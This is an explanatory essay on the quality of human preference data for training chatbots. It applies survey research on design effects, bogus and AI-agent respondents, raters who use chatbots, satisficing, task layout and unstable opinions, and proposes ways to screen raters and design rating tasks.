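Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two replies, and the true answer is half the time. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 means that raters' personal rates have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so about two thirds of raters choose the longer reply between 39 and 61 percent of the time. If 30 raters supply 1,000 comparisons each, even this small correlation produces a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The 30,000 comparisons then predict what other raters would choose only about as well as 590 independent ones would.

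| Raters | Comparisons each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 590 | ±4.0 points |
| 300 | 100 | 5.95 | 5,040 | ±1.4 points |
| 3,000 | 10 | 1.45 | 20,690 | ±0.7 points |

More work from the same raters adds almost nothing to the effective sample size. If each of the 30 raters did 2,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, it would rise from 589 to 594, and it can never pass 600 (30 / 0.05). Uneven workloads lower it. If half of the 30 raters did 82.5 percent of the work, as in Anthropic's select group, the original 30,000 comparisons would have an effective sample size of about 420.

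The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, and a developer should estimate it separately for each quality that matters. It may be close to zero for whether a program runs and much higher for whether a joke is funny. The formula applies to broad tendencies, such as a taste for length. A reward model also has to learn thousands of narrower things about different kinds of prompt, and a large number of prompts still helps with those even if there are few raters. The formula also doesn't cover any bias that all the raters share because of who signs up.

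### The case for keeping experienced raters

New raters cost money to find, test and train, and many will be poor at first. Experienced raters know the instructions, work faster and can explain what is going wrong. A small, stable team is the sensible choice for applying a written policy or checking code, where raters are supposed to reach the same answer. Someone who has read thousands of replies may be better at noticing padding or flattery, but may also be more irritated by a stock phrase that an occasional user would hardly notice.

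Survey designers weigh the cost of a new cluster against the value of more data from an old one. When every comparison is equally good, the most efficient number per rater is

m = √[(cost of adding a rater / cost of a comparison) × (1 − correlation) / correlation]

If a new rater costs $200 to recruit and train, a comparison costs $2 and the correlation is 0.05, the best number of comparisons per rater is about 44. The 30 raters with 1,000 comparisons each would cost $66,000. For the same money, the developer could have 229 raters do 44 each. That would yield only a third as many comparisons, but they would be worth about 3,200 independent ones, compared with 590 for the 30 raters.

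This calculation undervalues experience because it treats a rater's first comparison as being as good as the thousandth. If people need 50 comparisons to learn the task, the cost of those comparisons should be included in the cost of adding a rater. That would raise the cost here to $300 and the best number of comparisons per rater to about 53. At $2 a comparison, training would have to raise the cost of a new rater to about $105,000 before 1,000 comparisons per person made sense for a question of taste.

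### Caps, rotation and separate test raters

Capping each person's work directly limits how much of the dataset comes from a few raters. Some survey panels already limit how many questionnaires a member may take in a given period. On a rating platform, the cap should apply to a person's share of the dataset as well as their hours. The developer should tell raters about the cap in advance, since some will have counted on the income. A cap works only if each account belongs to a different person. It also lengthens the project, because the people it holds back are usually the fastest.

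The developer can deal with the effects of practice by bringing in some new raters every month and retiring some old ones, with enough overlap for both groups to judge the same pairs in the same week. Randomly assigning raters to lighter and heavier workloads, as in Pew's experiment, would show how much of any difference between new and veteran raters comes from practice rather than from who stays. If practice does change the ratings, the developer still has to decide which group's ratings to use. Newcomers may better represent people trying a chatbot for the first time, while veterans may better represent people who use one all day.

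To test whether a reward model has learned its raters' habits, the developer should keep some raters entirely out of the training data, as Geva and her co-authors recommended for language datasets in general. The developer can then measure how much more accurate the model is on new comparisons by the training raters than on comparisons by the held-out raters. Both sets should contain the same mix of prompts, or a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for a difference between people. With only 30 raters, a single test with three held out would give an unreliable result, so the developer should repeat the test ten times, leaving out a different three each time.

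## Screening out false identities, careless raters and AI-written answers

Opt-in panels can't be sure that every account belongs to a different, real person, because anyone can join, some people join several times, and every completed survey pays a small reward. A bogus respondent is a person or program that gives false or random answers to collect the reward.

Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, compared more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources for the Pew Research Center. Respondents counted as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly wrote answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 7 percent of those from a crowdsourcing platform, 4 to 6 percent of those from three opt-in sources, and 1 percent of those from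 two panels that recruit by post from random addresses. When asked what leaders in Washington should get done, some crowdworkers put the question into a search engine and pasted in parts of a biography of George Washington.

These respondents leaned towards approval, which skewed the results, whereas random answers would mostly have added noise. Among them, 78 percent approved of President Trump's performance and 84 percent approved of the health care law he wanted to repeal. Removing them lowered the share of people who thought the country was heading in the right direction by two percentage points in the opt-in panels and four on the crowdsourcing platform.

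Raters who score single replies from 1 to 5 could inflate the results in the same way. When raters compare two replies, they can't approve of both. If the replies appear in random order, someone who always clicks on the left one only adds noise.

### The Holocaust poll

In an opt-in poll that YouGov ran for *The Economist* in December 2023, 20 percent of American respondents under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth." The Pew Research Center repeated the question in January 2024 with 5,140 members of its probability panel. Only 3 percent of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group.

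A small number of bogus respondents can greatly inflate a rare opinion:

recorded share = (1 − b) × t + b × y

Here b is the bogus share of the sample, t is the true rate among genuine respondents, and y is the share of bogus respondents who say yes. If 3 percent of genuine respondents say yes, 10 percent of the sample is bogus and 90 percent of the bogus respondents say yes, the poll records 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 90, or about 12 percent. About three quarters of those who say yes are bogus. For the poll to record 20 percent, about one fifth of the sample would have to be bogus.

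An earlier experiment shows that such numbers are realistic. In February 2022, Pew asked people in an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of adults under 30 and 24 percent of people who described themselves as Hispanic said yes. The true rate rounds to zero, so nearly all of those answers were false.

Bogus respondents may not explain everything that was wrong with the *Economist* poll. The poll also found that 48 percent of young adults thought abortion should be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23 percent in Pew's survey. Even if every bogus respondent had chosen those answers, about a third of the young sample would have had to be bogus to produce the gap. The genuine young people in the two samples may also have differed.

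Sides (2024) warned in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* against dismissing all opt-in polls because of this one. YouGov is among the better firms, and opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election. The error, b × (y − t), grows with the difference between genuine and bogus respondents' answers, so bogus respondents can distort one poll badly and barely affect another. If both groups of voters split evenly, the poll comes out right.

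The same reasoning applies to preference data. If 73 percent of genuine raters prefer a reply and 10 percent of the pool clicks at random, 71 percent of the recorded choices favour it. The reward model then learns a score difference of 0.9 instead of 1.0, but the better-liked reply still gets the higher score. A habit that bogus raters share can do more harm. Suppose 45 percent of genuine raters prefer the longer of two replies, and 15 percent of the pool doesn't read them but picks the longer one nine times in ten. The longer reply then gets 52 percent of the recorded choices, and training pushes the language model towards longer replies even though most genuine raters prefer the shorter one.

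### False claims to belong to a scarce group

In the 2020 study, 30 percent of the bogus respondents said they were Hispanic, compared with 10 percent of all respondents. Kennedy and colleagues point out that the survey asked about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes-or-no question, so someone answering at random would say yes half the time. Researchers also have trouble finding enough young and Hispanic respondents, so people who claim to belong to these groups may qualify for more surveys.

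A rating pool that pays extra for scarce groups gives applicants the same reason to lie, and lying does more damage when the group is rarer. If 1,000 people apply, 20 of them belong to the group the developer wants, and 3 percent of the other 980 pretend to, the developer ends up with about 29 impostors and 20 real members. If half the applicants belonged to the group, the same rate of lying would produce only 15 impostors alongside 500 real members. A developer who recruits members of a small group to learn what they notice could therefore get most of its answers from impostors guessing what members would notice.

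The developer can reduce false claims about identity by asking about many traits at once, before applicants know which one qualifies them for the paid work, and by comparing the answers with what applicants said when they joined the platform. It can also check a medical licence or a degree with the issuer. But no document proves that someone is gay or a Buddhist, and demanding evidence would put off honest applicants.

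Even a verified profile may not belong to the person doing the work. *Data quality in online crowdsourced surveys* describes 2025 US federal indictments over schemes that paid people to impersonate legitimate survey takers. The impostors used virtual private networks, which can hide a computer's location.

### How many respondents are AI agents

In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that AI chatbots could infiltrate online surveys, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Two studies in 2026 estimated how often this happens and got very different results.

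Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and tested for AI agents, which are programs that complete a survey on their own. The tests flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent on every other platform. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used different tests on seven platforms, and between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed them.

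Prolific has a stake in the lower figures. It funded the study by Gordon and colleagues, built the main detector and employs two of the researchers, including Gordon. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the trial is weak evidence of how the detector would handle an agent built to evade it.

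The higher figures probably count some real people as AI agents. In the second study, 2.4 percent of the humans who took the tests in person failed them. If people at home failed at the same rate and the tests caught every agent, the true share of agents would range from about 4 to 40 percent across platforms. If 6 percent of people at home failed, perhaps because they were tired or using a phone, the best platform might have no agents. But the worst would still have about 37 percent, so false alarms at that rate can't explain the whole disagreement.

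The studies may also have counted different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when given the link, and agents that work within a panel without human involvement. Two of these researchers also have ties to Prolific. A test based on answers might flag a person who copies from a chatbot, whereas the main detector in Gordon's study looked for automation. Gordon and colleagues also recruited people whom researchers had previously rated highly, which would have kept out many bad accounts.

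A bad answer is weak evidence that a machine wrote it. In 2022, two psychologists concluded that people had written fewer than 3 percent of the questionnaire responses in their sample. Later papers attributed most of the bad responses to humans, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. The responses that Gordon's tests flagged on Mechanical Turk were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of old-fashioned scripts. The chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure.

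Agents were probably rare on well-run platforms and common on at least one that was badly run. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the situation was changing too fast to predict even a couple of months ahead, so these figures may soon be out of date.

### Which platforms supply better respondents

Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human answer quality between platforms had several times the effect of agents and AI-assisted answers. Platforms that recruit and manage their own members did best, and marketplaces that combine respondents from many suppliers did worst. In an earlier comparison, *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), Douglas, Ewell and Brauer also found that people on Prolific and CloudResearch followed instructions and gave meaningful answers more often than those on Mechanical Turk or Qualtrics.

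The direct panels charged more, but Gordon and colleagues found that they cost the least per response that met the study's quality standards. For example, if 90 percent of $3 responses and half of $2 responses are usable, each usable response costs $3.33 at the higher price and $4 at the lower one. A developer should therefore ask where a vendor gets its raters before spending much on filters.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

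A real person with a valid account can still use a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used one when asked to summarise research abstracts. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific and estimated the share at about 30 percent. Asking workers directly not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text, cut the estimate from 28 to 16 percent.

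Summarising an abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so these were close to worst cases. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about ordinary tasks. For the paper, 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their chat histories and records of completed studies. The researchers looked for times when a worker was using ChatGPT during a study, and an AI classifier judged whether the chatbot had supplied any part of an answer.

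Workers had used ChatGPT in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1 percent, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. More than two thirds of the workers had used it on a study at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

The true rate could be higher, because about three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers did not have. It could also be lower across Prolific as a whole, because some workers there don't use ChatGPT every week. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports a separate survey of 1,201 Prolific respondents, in which 6 percent admitted using AI to write or choose their answers. But people may not admit to it. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use did.

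A rater choosing between two short replies has little to gain from asking a chatbot, but one who has to write a page of grading criteria or justify every choice has much the same reason to use one as the people summarising abstracts. AI-written answers are therefore likely to be a bigger problem in the better-paid work. The concentration that Sehgal and colleagues found would also do more damage in a small pool. When 20 people supply 80 percent of the comparisons, as in Anthropic's early pool, one of them using AI throughout would affect about 4 percent of the data.

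When raters copy from a chatbot, the developer pays human rates for AI judgments, and those judgments can make a model look better than it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, openly showed AI suggestions to some of 410 annotators working on subjective questions. The suggestions did not make the annotators faster, but the annotators adopted many of them, which changed the distribution of labels. Language models then scored significantly higher when the researchers used those labels as the answer key.

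### Contractors dismissed for using AI

The companies that supply OpenAI's raters forbid them to use AI, but some do anyway. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI for "a little boost" and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

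These accounts show that the problem exists in commercial rating pools, but not how common it is. The contractors were anonymous, and people who have been dismissed or who review suspicious work will have seen more of it than most.

According to internal documents, reviewers should not use AI detectors because they are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and they are supposed to judge the overall pattern. Honest people can show each of these signs too, since experienced raters work fast and some people learned English from formal textbooks. Reviewers are also told not to reveal why they suspect someone, since that would help cheats hide, but this secrecy makes it hard for an innocent rater to answer the charge.

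A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. If 73 percent of genuine raters prefer one reply, a saboteur who always picks the other shifts the recorded share about three times as far as someone who clicks at random. The contractor doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of other people were also rating. Those other raters provide some protection when many people judge the same pair, but most pairs for InstructGPT had only one rater, so no one could outvote a bad choice.

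### Detecting a copied choice

Software that detects AI writing can't help when raters answer only by clicking. Prolific's AI detector covers only free text, but Sehgal and colleagues found that 53 percent of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing raters with one another instead. The developer has a chatbot judge the same pairs of replies, then groups together the pairs on which it gave the same answer, say "A". Within that group, a rater's score is

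score = rate of agreement with a peer on the same pair − rate of agreement with the peer's answers on other pairs

Someone who copies the chatbot will say "A" every time. These answers match the peer's answers on other pairs as often as on the same pair, so the score is zero. Random clicking also scores zero. If most people prefer A in 70 percent of these pairs and B in the rest, and careful raters choose the popular reply nine times in ten, two careful raters will agree on 82 percent of the pairs they share. Their answers to different pairs will match only 55 percent of the time, so each rater scores the difference, 0.27.

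The method works best when raters should reach similar answers. An honest rater who usually prefers the less popular reply would score −0.27 in this example, the same as a saboteur and well below the person who copied everything from a chatbot. A developer who used these scores to remove raters on questions of taste could therefore throw out a minority's real preferences. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also found that the method can't reliably catch people who form their own opinion and then decide when to substitute the chatbot's.

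### What each screen costs in honest raters

Some common checks can remove more honest people than cheats. In Pew's 2020 study, 84 percent of bogus respondents passed an attention check that told them to choose "Silver", and 87 percent passed a check for answering too fast. If 50 of 1,000 raters were bogus, the attention check would catch 8 of them. It would also remove about 10 honest raters if only 1 percent of the honest ones failed it.

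In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) tested three stronger screens for Pew on 11,114 people from an opt-in marketplace. The first used trap questions about things that are almost certainly false for everyone, such as having visited the International Space Station. The second was an automated prescreening service that checked people's answers and devices before the survey began. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a record in a national voter file.

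| Screen | Respondents removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, among those left | Problematic written answers, among those left | Harris's lead over Trump, among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 0 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 6 points |
| Voter-file match | 64% | 12% | About 12% | 7 points |

Prescreening removed about 3,400 more people than the trap questions did, with similar results. Many of those additional people were probably honest, though nobody can tell how many. The third column unfairly favors the trap questions, since they catch people who say yes to everything. But they also improved the written answers and roughly halved the tendency to choose the first option listed.

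Matching respondents to a voter file made the data worse because about half of them wouldn't give their name and address, and those who refused tended to be the honest ones. Only 3 percent of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who gave their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly another person. Rating platforms that require identity documents or face scans risk losing honest people who value their privacy, and someone using a stolen identity can still get through.

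All three screens made the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote less accurate, although two of them improved the data. Trump won by about two points, but genuine respondents in the sample favoured Harris. Bogus respondents disproportionately claimed to have voted for Trump, which offset the sample's lean towards Harris until the screens removed them. The Pew Research Center doesn't think bogus respondents lean Republican, because similar respondents in an earlier study claimed to have voted for Joe Biden, the winner in 2020. A developer should therefore be careful about judging a screen by whether it brings ratings closer to an expected result.

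Trap questions are harder to write for preference data because two honest people can disagree about which reply is better. Pairs in which one reply is plainly broken avoid this problem. They catch raters who click at random and saboteurs who don't spot the test, but not raters who ask a chatbot for the answer.

Removing raters for inconsistency is riskier. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from safety data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Those raters weren't necessarily cheating, since people often answer inconsistently when they have no settled opinion. Because the effect can be this large, developers should compare results with and without the removed raters before deciding whether to use the screen.

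Many buyers simply hire workers with a high approval rating. Sehgal and colleagues' figures suggest that this excludes almost no AI users. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the others. They also approved all 60 submissions that broke an explicit ban on AI and had a recorded payment decision. Kennedy and colleagues also doubt that a sample limited to workers with 95 percent approval can represent Americans of all abilities and education levels.

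Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining evidence about each worker across many studies. This can also protect honest raters, if the platform waits for more than one failure. Suppose an honest rater has a 5 percent chance of failing each check and a random clicker has a 50 percent chance. Removing everyone who fails at least one of five checks would exclude 23 percent of the honest raters and 97 percent of the clickers. Removing only those who fail at least two would exclude 2 percent of the honest raters and 81 percent of the clickers. These figures assume that failures are independent, but someone reading in a second language may fail several checks for that reason alone, so a person should look at the work before the platform closes the account.

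## Designing the task so that raters give their real judgment

An honest rater who does all the work without AI can still record a choice that doesn't reflect what they think. The replies may be long, the question may be vague, and the rater may have more comparisons to get through. Pollsters know this problem well because they ask people for quick opinions on subjects many have hardly considered.

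### Why people settle for an easy answer

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and fitting that judgment to one of the options. Eckman and colleagues point out that people can skip steps or go back, and can make errors at any of them. A rater comparing two replies about a tax form has to decide what "more helpful" means, recall something about tax, weigh the replies, and choose between "slightly better" and "much better".

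In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick used the term satisficing for when people give an acceptable answer instead of working out their real one. Some go through all four steps carelessly, while others skip the middle two and pick whatever looks reasonable. Krosnick argued that people satisfice more when the question is difficult, when they are less able to answer it, and when they have little motivation. All three conditions can occur in rating work. The replies may be technical, the rater may know little about the subject, and the two-hundredth comparison of the day is dull.

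| Shortcut in a survey | Likely form in a rating task | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first acceptable option | Choosing the reply on the left or at the top | Show the same pair in the opposite order |
| Agreeing with any statement | Accepting a label that an AI has filled in | Include some wrong labels |
| Giving the same answer all the way down a list (straight-lining) | Giving one reply the same score for accuracy, tone and clarity | Include a reply that is accurate but rude |
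| Choosing the midpoint | Scoring everything 4 out of 7, or calling every pair a tie | Include pairs with an obvious difference |
| Answering at random | Clicking on either reply | Repeat some pairs |
| No close equivalent | Choosing the longer reply because it looks more thorough | Pad one reply with repetition |

A rater may have good reason to prefer a longer reply, because it often does contain more. To test whether raters are judging by length instead, a researcher can pad a reply with three sentences that repeat what it already said. If raters like the padded version better, they probably are.

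### How shortcuts change the result

Shortcuts distort preference data by the same arithmetic as bogus respondents, and the effect again depends on which way they lean.

Suppose 80 percent of careful judgments favour reply A, but raters choose at random 30 percent of the time. The recorded share is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50, or 71 percent. Reply A still wins, but the reward model learns a score difference of 0.9 instead of 1.4.

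Suppose raters judge carefully in 70 percent of comparisons and favour the longer of two replies in 40 percent of those. In the other 30 percent, they go by appearance and pick the longer reply 80 percent of the time. The recorded share favouring the longer reply is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80, or 52 percent. With these preferences, the recorded majority switches from the shorter reply to the longer one once raters go by appearance in more than a quarter of comparisons.

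A developer can try to find and remove bogus respondents, but this may not work for satisficing (giving a good-enough answer to save effort), because every rater may do it some of the time. If every rater satisfices on three comparisons in ten, the data look the same as if three raters in ten did it every time.

If raters habitually pick the first reply, showing the replies in random order turns that bias into noise. Random order doesn't correct a preference for longer replies, because a reply's length is the same in either position.

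Even noise can do some harm if it is more common on some subjects than others. When raters guess more often on medical questions than on recipes, the reward model learns smaller score differences between medical replies. Training then improves those replies less, even if careful raters have equally strong preferences on both subjects.

### The layout of the screen and the order of the items

Design choices that look trivial can change the labels. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 American Prolific members to five versions of one task. Each person read up to 50 tweets and judged whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. In every version, three people rated each of the same 3,000 tweets.

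| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

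Kern and colleagues call this annotation sensitivity. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and they suspect it is the most common design because it needs the fewest clicks. Raters may have saved effort by ticking one box when both applied. Seeing the two categories together may also have led them to distinguish the categories more sharply. The hate speech box always came first, so the order may have mattered too. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not adding a version with the boxes reversed.

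In the last two versions, raters applied each label less often when its question came in the second pass. This is consistent with fatigue, which Kern and colleagues suspect but did not test.

The researchers also trained small text classifiers on each set of labels. Their accuracy at spotting offensive language, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets, ranged from 77 to 80 percent, and no version of the task was clearly best. Task design could affect a chatbot more or less than it affected these classifiers. The more immediate danger is a false comparison between releases. If a developer moves from two screens to one, the share of replies that raters call offensive could fall by seven points with no change in the chatbot.

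The preceding item can also affect a rating. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found evidence of this in three crowdsourced datasets. After a poor item, a rater might score the next one higher by contrast or lower by association. Eckman and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which the order of items also affected labels, and they recommend giving each rater a different random order. A reply then doesn't always follow the same item, so the effects tend to cancel out when several people rate it. If only one person rates a pair, as with most InstructGPT pairs, the influence stays in the data.

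### Labels that an AI has already filled in

Developers can save time by having a model suggest a label and asking a person to correct it, but agreeing then takes the least effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied how 2,784 Prolific members handled such suggestions. Participants checked carbon-emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew where every error was.

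Half of the participants only had to flag wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the right ones. Those who had to type missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, compared with 66). The extra work seems to have made people less willing to flag a figure, whether or not it was wrong.

Neither the accuracy of the AI's first three suggestions nor a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants changed how people treated the later suggestions. People caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the accounting rules. In Krosnick's terms, the bonus was meant to raise motivation, but the main problem was probably ability.

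People sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Volunteers who join a rating pool because they love chatbots may therefore be a poor choice for checking a chatbot's work. Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell how accurate people would have been without suggestions.

### When a rater has no preference to report

A clearer screen helps people report an opinion, but some people don't have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared Americans' answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier answers hardly predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many people had answered without holding any opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Critics later argued that vague questions could cause much of this instability even among people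 who had opinions.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They contend that preference data contain non-attitudes as well as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. To look for both, they searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once.

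The researchers found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 136 of these cases (20 percent), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, reply and model were all identical. One participant scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to confusion or inattention, such as a high score for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and one to a real but unsettled view.

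This sample is small and includes only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers also classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which helps explain why every case involving a greeting or a thank-you counted as a non-attitude. Some of these ratings may instead have differed because PRISM's participants started each conversation by scoring up to four replies together, and the researchers did not ensure that the other replies on the screen were the same. A participant might reasonably give the same greeting 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside three better ones.

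In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 17 percent of 281 comparisons, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for help raising its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the average scores for those two prompts were 80 and 65, so many raters may have seen a real difference between them.

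PluriHarms also reports that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. It measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with a random baseline for that person. The more inconsistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points less harmful on average, so removing the most inconsistent people raised the scores. But someone who gives a mild privacy question 20 and a serious one 90 may be judging carefully, so although the result is good evidence that the choice of filter matters, it is weak evidence that the original verdicts were wrong.

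Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections:

- *The raters were just inattentive.* They reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and that it varied with the content. The first half of this answer is weak, because someone can pass a check and then skim the next fifty greetings.
- *A person who picks A three times in four has a weak preference, which a reward model can learn.* They agree when the person is weighing real considerations. They disagree when nothing lies behind the choice, or when it follows the wording or the order on the screen.
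- *The errors average out, or a better statistical model of noise could absorb them.* They answer that the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction, towards leniency, and that an absent opinion and a confusing question need different remedies.
- *Human preferences matter less as developers turn to other training methods.* They accept that this may happen but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on human judgments.

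They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in commercial data or whether removing unstable ratings would improve the reward model.

### Strain that many raters share

Working conditions could shift many raters' judgments at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to favour replies that comfort the user at length over replies that move on to practical help. Raters at one vendor often have the same material, quotas and schedules, so their judgments might all shift in the same direction.

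In one illustration, a fifth of the comparisons come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. This raises the recorded share of choices for that reply by three points (0.2 × 15), however many raters there are. An increase from 50 to 53 percent raises the difference in reward scores by 0.12.

Training can magnify this small change. In the optimal solution to the RLHF objective, the odds that the language model gives one reply rather than another are multiplied by e^(0.12/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, the odds more than triple. A three-point bias from length or screen layout would have the same effect.

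The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but has no data yet. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little evidence about people who rank chatbot replies. Their planned pilot would look for the predicted comforting style in three public versions of one model, but it could not show that stressed raters had caused that style. A developer could test this more directly by randomly varying when raters see the distressing conversations already in their workload, then checking whether their choices on a standard set of paired replies change.

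### Telling a hard item from a tired rater

You can't tell from a single label which of these problems affected it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* separates hard items from unreliable raters. It also distinguishes a rater's own reading of an item, which may be a legitimate difference of opinion, from errors caused by the rater's general habits or by temporary conditions such as fatigue. If two people disagree about whether a joke is offensive and each gives the same answer a month later, they probably have different views. If both change their answers, the joke may be ambiguous, or perhaps neither person has a view.

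The paper uses one dataset, in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first. Two months later, the same people judged their own and one another's labels and explanations. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, differences between the sentence pairs accounted for most of the variation they could attribute to a source. When they counted only the labels that raters themselves later rejected, nearly all of that variation came from differences between raters. The same labels can therefore point to a problem with either the sentence pairs or the raters, depending on whether the developer assumes there is one right answer.

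Chew and colleagues conclude that the raters in this task had stable, differing interpretations. But there were only four raters, so one unusually self-critical person could account for much of the difference between them. The theory is useful for planning a rating task, but it needs testing on more people and on other kinds of judgment, including preferences between chatbot replies.

### Better ways to set up the task

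Repeating a few items is a cheap way to find out how much of the data is noise. *Consistency is Key* (2023) did this for four language tasks and found that people contradicted themselves as well as one another. If raters sometimes choose at random and otherwise always make the same choice, then

share of random choices = 1 − √(2 × share of repeats that match − 1)

If 74.5 percent of repeated answers match, the estimated share of random answers is 30 percent. The developer in the first example could then work back from the recorded 71 percent to the true 80 percent. The repeats should be far enough apart that people don't remember their first answer.

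Showing raters the same comparison twice won't catch someone who always picks the longer reply, because they will make the same choice both times. The developer also needs to repeat some comparisons with the order of the replies swapped and others with one reply padded. A handful of repeats is a poor basis for dismissing a rater, because someone who matches their earlier choice 90 percent of the time still has a 7 percent chance of matching on seven or fewer out of ten repeats.

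The rating software should shuffle both the items and the two replies in each pair, and record the order. The developer can then check whether the reply shown first wins more than half the time. No layout was clearly best in Kern's experiment, so the researchers suggest using more than one. This also lets the developer see how much the results depend on the layout.

Forcing raters to choose between two replies makes them pick at random when they have no preference. They should be able to say that the replies are about equally good or, as a separate option, that they cannot judge. A tie is a real comparison, while a pair that a rater cannot judge should go to someone with the right knowledge. Raters can also use either option to avoid effort. Beck's experiment suggests that people avoid answers that require extra typing, so if raters have to explain why they chose a reply, they should have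 to explain a tie too.

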